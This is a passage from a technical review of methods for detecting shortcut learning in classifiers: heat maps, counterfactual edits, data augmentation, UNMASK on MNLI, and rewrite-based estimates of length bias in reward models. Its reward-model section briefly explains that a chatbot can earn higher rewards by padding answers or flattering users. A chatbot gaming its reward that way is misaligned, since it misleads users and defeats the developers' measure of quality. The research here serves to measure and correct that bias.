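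It is also unclear whether the classifier detects reliance on the mark. On unmarked three-dimensional shapes from classes that never had the mark in training, Integrated Gradients scored 0.98 to 1.00. Ideal heat maps would score about 0.5 on such images, because the mark plays no part in the prediction. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a shortcut changes how a model extracts features even for unrelated classes. Training on altered images might also change a model's heat maps in general, whether or not the model uses the mark. Testing models that were trained on the altered images but do not use the mark would help to separate these explanations.

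### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Several newer tests still use shortcuts that the researchers knew about. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), the researchers planted a shortcut by adding coughs to recordings of emotional speech. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance), and the researchers expect that they would also reveal the shortcut to someone unaware of it. That is plausible if the person happens to pick clips with coughs. But a model trained without the planted coughs also gave the cough some weight, so this listener would face the same false-alarm problem as the auditor with the dog photographs.

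In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square on training images of sheep, and the model then mistook many unmarked sheep for cows. Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, highlighted the sheep in one of these misclassified images, which did not reveal the square's role. Bacha and George then identified the training images that had most influenced the prediction and mapped which of their pixels mattered. This map highlighted the square. The method does not need a marked test image, but it requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The test also started from a visible error, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

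Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, came closer to a blind test. They chose recordings of five pairs of sounds that naturally occur together, such as applause and laughter, and trained a classifier to recognise one sound in each pair. Without being given the pairs, their system finds the moments that most influence the classifier, uses six audio-language models to describe them, and uses a language model to extract recurring concepts. It keeps a concept if at least three of the six models agree on it.

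A shortcut counted as learned if average recall fell significantly on clips without the accompanying sound, which happened for four pairs. For three of them, the system's output included the sounds laughter, male speech and speaking, but for birds and wind it was only "continuous sound". Recall did not fall significantly for the remaining pair, dogs and clocks, and the output for that pair did not include a clock.

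These are good results for an unprompted system, but the checks are fairly loose. The clips with and without the second sound were different recordings, so some may have been harder. Even a bird classifier trained without wind had a higher recall on the windy clips (0.85) than on the others (0.76), which could account for nearly half the fall from 0.89 to 0.71 in the classifier trained with wind. The scoring also largely leaves out false alarms, because a clean model's explanation counted as correct if it included the target sound, whatever else it listed. For applause, the list also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to the audio-language models misidentifying the applause, but they see the other two as possible shortcuts in the data, which would need a separate test of reliance to confirm.

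With ordinary photographs, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, planted nothing and named no shortcut in advance. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, here 196, and turns each into a token. Because it can process any number of tokens, they could leave one out without painting a grey square over the image. They recorded how much each removal lowered the model's confidence in the correct class and compared patches inside and outside a box that people had drawn around the object:

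maximum spuriosity index = largest fall outside the box / largest fall inside it

If removing part of a watermark lowers confidence by 0.10, and the largest fall from removing a patch of the object is 0.05, the maximum index is 2. A second index uses average falls instead of the largest ones. On images that all three tested models classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for a model trained with labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 for two models first trained without them. By following up high values, the researchers found watermarks in ImageNet photographs and, in a set of mammograms, patches outside the breast area.

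This method can find shortcuts that nobody suspected, but the index measures where the features a model uses are located, not whether they are shortcuts. "Space bar" had one of the highest class averages, at 4.99 for the model trained with labels, because the box contains only the bar and the model also uses the keyboard around it. The keyboard is not a shortcut, because it remains a good clue to a space bar wherever people use the model. A watermark printed across the object would count as core even if it were a shortcut. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a mark that spans several patches, since the model may still recognize the class from the rest of the mark. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the index against known shortcuts, so its error rate on photographs like these is unknown.

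A high index is therefore best treated as a reason to test further. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) includes such a test for text. A language model proposes patterns that might be shortcuts, and the method keeps a pattern only if editing it out of the text lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

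## Edited inputs and counterfactual data augmentation

An auditor who can remove the tag from an X-ray without changing anything else can directly measure how much the model relies on the tag. The original and edited images form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. Developers make rough versions of such pairs whenever they change an irrelevant part of an input to see whether the prediction changes. Veitch and colleagues formalise these stress tests using counterfactual pairs.

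If x is the original input and x′ the edited one, model f's reliance on the feature for that input is f(x) − f(x′). Measuring this requires neither ignorability nor overlap in the recorded data, because the auditor creates the combinations missing from the records. One edited image is enough to tell models A and B apart, even when the tag and the opacity always agree in the records.

### What makes an edit valid

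The edit has to be well defined. "Remove the tag" could mean painting the corner black or filling it with whatever untagged scans usually show there, and a model might respond differently to the two. "Make the reply less polite" allows far more versions. Each version has its own effect, so the estimand is undefined until the auditor specifies which one to use.

The edit must also be clean, meaning it changes the target feature and nothing else the model responds to. Otherwise f(x) − f(x′) combines the effects of everything that changed, such as politeness and length when a less polite reply is also shorter. A clean edit can change features the model ignores, but the auditor rarely knows which features those are.

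The auditor needs to know that the correct label has stayed the same before calling the change in output a fault. If deleting "not" turns a contradiction into an agreement, a good model should change its prediction. Checking the label also partly tests whether the edit is clean. It catches edits that change the core feature enough to change the label, but misses those that only weaken the feature, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

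Lastly, the edited input should still resemble real ones, or the model's output may reflect the strangeness of the input. This condition can conflict with the clean-edit condition. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates the conflict with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that contains hardly any women with beards. An existing method left visible artifacts when it added beards to women's faces, while the paper's own method, which keeps images realistic, had trouble adding them. When the paper's method was used to edit the attribute "male", it left hair length unchanged but also removed make-up, because men in the collection rarely wear it. An editor that learns from the data what looks realistic also learns which features occur together, and those are often the features an auditor wants to separate.

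*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that language models may react to any change in a prompt, even one that preserves its meaning. If swapping a person's gender changes 12% of a model's answers, but replacing a few neutral words with synonyms changes 11%, the auditor has little evidence that gender matters. The paper therefore recommends comparing the targeted edit with one that preserves meaning. This comparison matters most for measures that ignore direction, such as the share of answers that change, because random reactions add up in these measures but tend to cancel in an average of signed differences. The comparison does not reveal side effects that only the targeted edit has, such as making the text shorter. Auditors can address this by rewriting the text twice and comparing the two rewrites.

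In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models judged the edits and were not told which text was edited or which attribute should have changed. The researchers kept an edit only if both judges found that the shortcut had changed and the core feature had not, with no loss of fluency and no other major change in meaning. This screening makes the remaining pairs more trustworthy but narrows the estimand. If an editor fails mostly on texts in which the shortcut and the core feature are hard to separate, the average effect describes only the easier texts.

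### Testing a model and training one

Researchers also train models on edited pairs, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. This training produces a different model. Comparing it with the original model measures the effect of the augmented training, whereas comparing one model's outputs on an edited pair measures the effect of the edit on that model.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) made the method well known with *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, while keeping each text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They gave each of 2,440 reviews to two workers, rejected about 2% of the revisions and picked one revision per review. The edits changed the core feature, sentiment, and left possible shortcuts such as genre unchanged.

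The table shows the percentage of reviews classified correctly by a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear model of word frequencies, and by BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
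| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

An SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on revised ones. It evidently responded too little to the words that the workers had changed, but the pairs do not show what it relied on instead, because the workers left the other words unchanged. For a linear model, the weights can show this. Kaushik and colleagues found that "romantic" had a positive weight and "horror" a negative one.

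Some of the fall in accuracy may not come from reliance on shortcuts. One worker made a review negative by writing that Atlantis was "supposed to be" fantastic, and another put quotation marks around "deep" to signal sarcasm. A model that only counts words would have difficulty classifying these revisions even if it used no shortcut. The revised reviews also differed enough from real ones for BERT to tell them apart 77.3% of the time.

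Training on both versions works because each unedited word then occurs about equally often with both labels. Each review of a horror film appears in a negative and a positive version, so "horror" no longer predicts the label. Such words lost their influence in the model trained on both versions. BERT was also more accurate on Yelp reviews after combined training (89.4%) than after training on the same number of original reviews (85.3%).

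The improvement on Yelp could have occurred even if the earlier model had used no shortcut, because pairs that differ in only a few words also make it easier to learn which words express sentiment. To find out what the earlier model relied on, an auditor has to run that model on pairs in which the suspected shortcut changes.

A gain in accuracy after training on edited examples may not come from the editing. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) examined this using SNLI, a standard data set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Adding edited examples to the training data helped models on other data, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples helped as much, and the gain was associated with a greater variety of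 phrases. The edited examples sometimes made models less robust on challenging cases. The paper still describes edited pairs as useful test data.

### When edits cover only part of the task

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes these mixed results to the fact that editors usually change only some of the core features, and training then treats the others like shortcuts.

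They show this with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1, and each feature is y times a constant plus random noise with variance 1. The squared constants add up to 1 for the core features and also for the shortcut features, so the two sets are equally strong. A complete edit reverses the label and all the core features but leaves the shortcut features unchanged. In the combined original and edited data, the shortcut features are then unrelated to the label and get zero weight. If the edit reverses only some of the core features, the remaining core features also become unrelated to the label and get zero weight.

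To measure the damage, we can compare each trained model with the ideal one, which uses all the core features and no shortcut, on data in which the shortcut carries no information. Let a be the share of the core features' squared strength that the edits cover. The mean squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is

- without augmentation: 1/6
- with augmentation: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

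Complete edits (a = 1) reduce the difference to zero, and edits that cover a quarter of the core raise it to 0.3. On these formulas, augmentation worsens performance whenever a is below one half. Joshi and He state a threshold of about 0.767, which does not follow from their assumptions, but their point holds with either threshold. In this example, the augmented model does not rely on the shortcut at any value of a, so performance can get worse even when augmentation removes that reliance.

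They applied the same logic to SNLI, sorting human edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words or adding a negation. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type. After training on insertions, it classified 79.3% of insertion examples correctly, but only 67.8% of word replacements and 55.0% of negations. A model trained on 1,400 unedited examples reached 75.2% on word replacements and 69.3% on negations. Training on phrase replacements generalized better to other types, probably because that category is broad and includes many other edits.

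With the number of examples fixed, adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, another inference data set. But RoBERTa was still less accurate with the full mixture of edits (70.0%) than with ordinary examples (73.8%). BERT did about equally well with either (60.2% and 59.7%).

The edits also strengthened two known shortcuts in the data. Hypotheses that contain "no" or "not" are often contradictions in SNLI, and even more often among the edited examples. Workers can create a contradiction by adding "not", which changes the core feature and the shortcut at the same time. Joshi and He tested models on examples with a negation word but no contradiction. On one such set, accuracy fell from 57.5% with ordinary training to 49.6% with augmented training, and on another it fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

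The second shortcut is word overlap. A hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is often entailed by it, and the edited data strengthened this association too. It is unclear whether models came to rely on it more, because accuracy on the examples designed to expose it was below 10% after both kinds of training.

### Finding and testing patterns automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK, released in August 2026, to search for shortcuts like these and then test whether a given model uses them. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, partly because earlier research had established which shortcuts these models use.

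The language model GPT-4o first reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, for instance by checking whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. A computer can then count the patterns exactly and later check whether an edit has removed one. UNMASK therefore misses shortcuts that a line of code cannot express, such as topic or style. Merging duplicates and discarding faulty code left 172 of the 625 candidates.

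A statistical filter then looks for patterns associated with a label. It computes the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label among examples with the pattern divided by the odds among those without it. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant in one part of the data, after correction for multiple testing, and again in a part held back for replication. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. The steps so far examine only the data, not the model.

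UNMASK next takes examples that have the pattern but a different label, and checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often than it does when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed this screening for both models. As with the errors on tagged X-rays of healthy patients, this could happen because the examples are hard for other reasons, so UNMASK then edits the text.

GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the rewritten example without being shown the intended label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. UNMASK then runs the classifier on each accepted pair and records how the probability of the associated label changes. It confirms a pattern if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives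 a p-value below 0.01.

The table lists the ten patterns, with the average change for BERT in percentage points.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| They share over half the words of the shorter text | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| They share over 40% of all their distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
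| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one text | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
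| Absolute words in both texts, negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

UNMASK confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model. The only pattern it confirmed for neither model had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava rightly conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it, but they go too far in treating this pattern as unused. Its average change of −7.4 points was larger than that of two patterns they did confirm. The lack of confirmation reflects a shortage of data, not a failure of identification. The pattern is rare, so the test had only 27 pairs, and by their calculation it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of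 the size observed. About 80 pairs would have raised this chance to roughly 80% at the usual 5% significance level.

### How clean were the edits?

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, 50 from MNLI and 50 from a data set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Of these, 94 preserved the label (45 from MNLI and 49 from the comments) and 98 removed the pattern.

This is a good result, but the remaining errors can bias the test towards finding reliance. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases in which the rewrite had softened the original, for instance from "never" to "rarely". Softening a contradiction lowers the probability that any competent model gives to "contradiction", and UNMASK counts that drop as evidence of reliance. If a tenth of the edits had this fault and each lowered the probability by 70 points, the average would fall by 7 points without any reliance, about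 as much as the smallest confirmed effects. Borderline cases are unlikely to cause so large a drop, and on a lenient reading all 50 edits preserved the label, but a smaller bias is quite possible. Removing word overlap has a similar side effect, because entailment is harder to recognize when the two texts use different words.

RoBERTa's results offer some reassurance, because both models were tested on the same edits. For the pattern that combines words such as "there" and "is" with "no" or "none", BERT's probability fell clearly while RoBERTa's barely changed (t-statistics of −3.13 and −0.11). If those edits had weakened the contradictions, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen too.

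The measured effects also cannot be attributed to single patterns. When an example contains several patterns, UNMASK prompts GPT-4o to remove them together and attributes the full change to each. In an example about temples in Nepal, one edit removed four of the ten patterns. The three versions of word overlap are so similar that an edit will often remove all three. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the measured change as an upper bound on each pattern's own contribution.

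To see why, let f(A, B) be the model's probability when patterns A and B are both present, and write 0 for a pattern that has gone. The measured fall splits into two parts:

f(A, B) − f(0, 0) = [f(A, B) − f(0, B)] + [f(0, B) − f(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing A alone, and the second is the effect of then removing B. If the second is zero or positive, A's own effect is at most the measured fall and may be zero. But if removing B raises the probability, A's own effect is larger than the measured fall, and the bound fails. For example, if the joint fall is 8 points and removing B adds 2, removing A alone must have lowered the probability by 10 points.

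All ten patterns that UNMASK found in the online comments passed the joint test. But when Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, they could no longer confirm that BERT relied on interjections (p = 0.068), although the joint edits had lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 points.

Citing Joshi and He, they kept the edits out of training. They retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced by the confirmed patterns, then used the edits to measure reliance again. The average effect of removing a pattern fell by 62%. But accuracy also fell, from 62% to 38%, in the worst of six groups defined by label and negation. An auditor who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that reliance on negation had increased.

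### Sentiment words that must keep their sentiment

UNMASK also searched two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, for shortcuts in sentiment classification. The patterns it found were mostly lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent", or "stupid" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. It used BERT to test the patterns that had enough examples, and confirmed none of the 5 from SST-2 or the 8 from IMDB. The average changes were −0.26 and −0.67 points, respectively.

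Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since reviewers use such words to express the sentiment that the label records. They also write that models have learned to ignore these correlations, but that does not follow. The edit has to remove "terrible" and keep the review negative, so GPT-4o has to express the same opinion in other words. The test therefore measures the effect of a particular word while the sentiment stays fixed. A model that only adds up positive and negative expressions could show no change, because the edit replaces one negative expression with another.

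Deleting "terrible" without replacing it would measure how much the model uses the word. The model's output would probably change a lot, but that would not be a fault, because the deletion also alters the sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava have some evidence that BERT uses the information. When they erased the corresponding directions from its internal features, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. The erasure may have removed much else, but this drop would be surprising if the model ignored sentiment words.

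The zeros are therefore best read as a failure to find a *shortcut* among these words in one training run of one model. They are also a partial check on the method, because they show that rewriting by GPT-4o does not always lower a classifier's confidence.

The negation patterns have a similar ambiguity. In the Nepal example, the original hypothesis says that temples may not take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. The edited one says that they "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". Neither of these words is on UNMASK's list, so the code treats the negation as removed even though the sentence is still negative. A model that relies on negation in general might not react to this edit, and the measured effect would then be too small.

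### Averaging predictions over edits

Edited inputs can also correct a model's predictions without retraining it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) averages the model's predictions over versions of each input, one for every value of a known shortcut. To decide whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, for example, it averages the predictions for a biography written about a man and the same biography written about a woman.

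If the average gives each version a fixed weight, it no longer depends on the gender in the original text, provided that the edits are clean. The difficulty is choosing the weights. Matton and colleagues assume that the label and the shortcut affect the text separately and that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. Each prediction then follows a simple rule:

log-odds of the prediction with shortcut value s = log-odds of the ideal prediction + λ(s)

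The ideal prediction uses only the core content, and λ(s) is the logarithm of the ratio of the frequency of s in one class to its frequency in the other.

Suppose that 95% of paralegals and 5% of attorneys in the training data are women, and that the core content of a biography makes "paralegal" 80% likely. The model gives "paralegal" a probability of 0.987 for the female version and 0.174 for the male version. The average of the two is 0.58. To recover 0.80, we have to weight each version by the probability of that gender in the training data given the core content, which is 0.77 for female and 0.23 for male.

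Matton and colleagues point out that these weights depend on the training distribution and that the trained model and unlabelled test data do not, in general, identify them. In the example, the model would have returned the same two predictions if 99.7% of paralegals and 50% of attorneys had been women and the core content had made "paralegal" 97.4% likely. Other training distributions would fit any ideal prediction between 0.174 and 0.987, so this range is the identified set. The pair shows how strongly the model relies on gender but not what it should have predicted. Within this set-up, knowing how common each profession is would be enough to identify the ideal predictions, because only one set of them would have the right average over the test data.

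Without such a fact, Matton and colleagues have two options. The first is to use fixed weights, such as ½ and ½. The resulting averages rank inputs in the same order as the ideal predictions, although the probabilities themselves are off. In the example, 0.58 is too low, but a biography with a higher ideal prediction would also get a higher average. The second is to estimate the weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. These weights are right if those probabilities match the training data and the edits do not make one version less probable than the other for unrelated reasons, such as clumsier phrasing.

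They choose between the two with three tests that need no labels. They use the model's own weights only if:

- changing the shortcut moves the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average, since otherwise the weights hardly matter;
- the typical input does not put more than 80% of the weight on the same version, which could be a sign of poor edits or unreliable text probabilities;
- the weights vary with the core content as the model's predictions imply, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

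Matton and colleagues use equal weights if any test fails. The tests can reveal violations of the assumptions but cannot prove that the assumptions hold, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that weights can be wrong even if they have not collapsed onto one version.

They tested the method on occupations and on grading solutions to mathematics problems, where the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. They fine-tuned six open language models on data with a strong association between shortcut and label, then reversed the association in the test. The table shows the average AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. During fine-tuning, some models learned to predict the whole text and others only the label.

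| Method | Maths, whole text | Occupation, whole text | Maths, label only | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Model's own weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Choice by the three tests | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Retraining on balanced data, no edits | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

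The model's own weights did well after training on the whole text and poorly after training on the label alone. Training on the whole text meant that the model's text probabilities could match the training data. The three tests mostly picked the better option without information about how the models were trained. Models with no fine-tuning also followed the user's opinion closely, and their AUC in mathematics rose from 0.113 to 0.609 with equal weights.

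The mathematics edits change almost nothing else in the input, because a program swaps one opinion sentence for another. For the biographies, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender. Claude Sonnet checked the result, and a program compared the lengths and looked for leftover gender markers. Matton and colleagues discarded rewrites that failed. The test set includes only paralegals whose biographies Claude Opus could write in every version, so the results may be better than they would be for all biographies.

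Removing the shortcut lowers performance if the association still holds. When the test data had the same association as the training data, the unedited models trained on the whole text reached an AUC of 0.961 in mathematics and 0.988 for occupations. With the selected weights, these fell to 0.725 and 0.921. The opinion and the gender were still informative in that test, so averaging them away discarded useful evidence.

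## Correcting for imperfect rewrites in reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a chatbot's response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses where people have picked the better one. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that get high rewards. If the reward model relies on length or tone, the chatbot can get higher rewards by padding its answers or flattering the user.

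To measure how much a reward model relies on length or flattery, an auditor needs a longer or more flattering version of the same response. A program can swap one opinion sentence for another, as in the mathematics test of Matton and colleagues, but no program can lengthen a text without changing anything else. Auditors therefore ask a language model to rewrite the response, and the rewrite changes other features too.

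### Length and quality in recorded scores

Long responses tend to get high rewards. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 and 0.37 for two reward models whose training had aimed to remove length bias. These correlations are not by themselves evidence that the models rely on length, because longer answers are often better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality of a response into its desirability, which does not depend on length, and the amount of information in it, which usually grows with length.

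Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that recorded scores from a panel of LLM judges (language models that grade responses) cannot by themselves separate quality from length. Suppose that quality and length are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and that one judge's score equals the quality and another's equals the length. If the judges swapped roles, the joint distribution of their scores would be the same, so even unlimited scores would not show which judge to trust. Lengthening a response without changing its quality would show this, because only the score of the judge that measures length would change.

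*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the non-spurious factors behind preference data can be identified under assumptions about how those factors produce the text. This is consistent with Shin and Sala's example, which shows that some such assumptions are necessary.

Edits can provide evidence that a correlation is not causal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that length was among the features that best predicted how far two Gemma models differed in their scores for a text. The researchers then had a language model compress the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps to about 69% of their length. The gap changed by only 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21, so length apparently did not cause it. This test would not have detected a length bias that both models shared.

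### What a rewrite changes besides the attribute

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to change one attribute of a response at a time, with instructions such as to make it longer "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o made other changes anyway. When it shortened a film review, it also removed stray formatting tags. It corrected "ssd's" to "SSDs", and when a response was a question, it sometimes answered it. Asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative, it changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size".

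Such changes violate the clean-edit condition, and the auditor cannot simply list them and subtract their effects. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that expanding a text may change its fluency or style even when the expansion adds no information. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which trains reward models on rewritten answers, calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and uses approximations instead.

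### Rewriting twice

Because rewrites are imperfect, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) compares two texts that have both been through the rewriter. Let r₀ be the reward of the original response, r₁ the reward after GPT-4o reverses the attribute, and r₂ the reward after GPT-4o reverses it back.

The raw estimate ignores the rewrites. It is the average r₀ of responses with the attribute minus the average r₀ of those without it, so it mixes the effect of length with that of anything that goes with length. The other two estimates start from a difference for each response:

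| | Response has the attribute | Response lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | r₀ − r₁ | r₁ − r₀ |
| Double rewrite | r₂ − r₁ | r₁ − r₂ |

In one example from Reber and colleagues, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel. The review begins "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date", and ArmoRM, a reward model, scores it 0.064. GPT-4o changes the first word to "Picture" but also corrects the spelling, which raises the score to 0.096. GPT-4o then changes the first word back to "Imagine", and the score is 0.095. The single rewrite gives an effect of 0.064 − 0.096 = −0.032, as if starting with a vowel lowered the reward. The double rewrite gives 0.095 − 0.096 = −0.001, which is close to zero because both texts have the typos corrected.

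Averaging these differences over the responses that have the attribute estimates the effect on those responses, usually called the average treatment effect on the treated. Averaging over the rest estimates the effect on the untreated. The effect on all responses is the average of the two, weighted by group size. The two effects can differ a lot, because making a helpful answer worse may lower the reward more than improving an unhelpful one raises it.

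### Why the side effects cancel

For a given prompt, write a response as a combination of S, the attribute under test; K, the features that the rewriter keeps, such as topic and language; and M, the features that it may also change, such as spelling and formatting. Reber and colleagues make two assumptions:

- Side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o adds or removes the attribute, the new M comes from the same distribution.
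- Side effects do not interact with the attribute. The reward is a sum, r = g(S, K) + h(M).

Let H be the average of h(M) after a rewrite. For a response with the attribute, the expected rewards are

- original: g(1, K) + h(M)
- rewrite: g(0, K) + H
- rewrite of the rewrite: g(1, K) + H.

The last minus the middle is g(1, K) − g(0, K). This equals the true effect, because changing only S in the original would leave h(M) unchanged. The same argument holds for a response without the attribute, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The averages of the double-rewrite differences therefore converge on the true average effects as the number of responses grows.

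Using a single rewrite gives an error in the estimated effect of h(M) − H for responses with the attribute and H − h(M) for those without it. If rewriting generally raises rewards, the estimate is too small for the first group and too large for the second. These errors cancel in the overall average if the groups are the same size and their original texts are equally untidy, but not if typos occur mainly in one group.

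The first assumption matters more than the second. Suppose the attribute raises the reward only in texts with typos, so the reward is no longer a sum. The double rewrite then gives zero because it compares two clean texts. Zero is wrong for the original texts but right for texts in GPT-4o's style. So without the second assumption, the double rewrite still identifies the attribute's effect in the rewriter's kind of prose. This may even be the more useful quantity when the reward model will score a chatbot's tidy output. But if side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite, they bias the estimate for any kind of text.

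### Tests where the answer should be zero

Reber and colleagues tested the correction on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly matter to a reward model. In their published examples, the reviews that start with a vowel contain scrambled words such as "moive" and "teh". GPT-4o corrected many of these when it changed the opening. Across the four such reviews, the average estimated effect on ArmoRM's score is −0.018 with a single rewrite and 0.000 with a double rewrite.

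The examples also show a weakness in this test, because two of the four rewrites failed to change the attribute. One review went from "Up until" to "Until", which still starts with a vowel. The double rewrite then compares two texts that both have the attribute, so it would give roughly zero even if the attribute mattered. The test shows that the typos cancel, but not that the method would detect a real effect.

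A larger test used a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, as the reward model and length as the attribute. Reber and colleagues assumed that the true effect of length was close to zero, because the classifier is accurate and a longer review is not more positive. They drew samples of 9,148 film reviews in which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. As the correlation between length and sentiment grew, the raw estimate became large, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The most extreme sample had no short positive reviews or long negative ones, so recorded scores could not be used to compare long and short reviews of the same sentiment, but GPT-4o could write the missing reviews.

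They then measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while making helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The raw estimate rose, but the double-rewrite estimate changed little. This is weaker evidence, since nobody knows the true effect and a method with a constant error would also give a stable estimate.

### Length bias in actual reward models

On real reward models, the raw and double-rewrite estimates differed substantially. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 looked strongly biased towards length in the raw comparison, but much less so after double rewriting. Part of its reported length bias was apparently a preference for other qualities that long responses tend to have. The company NCSOFT tried to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX with another model. By the double-rewrite estimate, that model had no length bias left, but it now penalised complex language. ArmoRM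 also had little length bias, and it did not penalise complex language. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough for routine use.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied double rewriting to answers to 100 questions and found that length still affected the scores of four other reward models, all trained on the same preference data. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while people shown the same pairs preferred it 33.7% of the time.

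People liked the longer versions less, presumably because GPT-4o had added filler, so a good reward model should prefer the shorter version in most pairs. If the versions had differed only in length, a model that ignored length would have picked each about half the time, and the models' 60.1% preference for the longer one would be a modest excess. Because quality also differed, the 26-point gap between models and people is a better measure of the fault, although it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

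### When the second rewrite cannot restore the attribute

Double rewriting assumes that GPT-4o can undo its own change, but for helpfulness it often cannot. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original response answers a question about hit songs with a list of five titles and their chart positions, and scores 0.102. The unhelpful rewrite, "Here are some songs from the 2000s", scores 0.059. When asked to make this rewrite helpful again, GPT-4o wrote an introduction to a list but no list, which scored 0.068. It had no way to recover the titles, and in this implementation it did not even see the user's question.

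The estimated effect of helpfulness here is 0.043 with the single rewrite and 0.009 with the double rewrite. The larger estimate is surely closer to the true effect, because the last text is still unhelpful.

The next table gives ArmoRM's average scores over all the published examples of three attributes. The groups are far too small to estimate the effects in general, but they show how the two methods' results can differ.

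| Attribute and original responses | Examples | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
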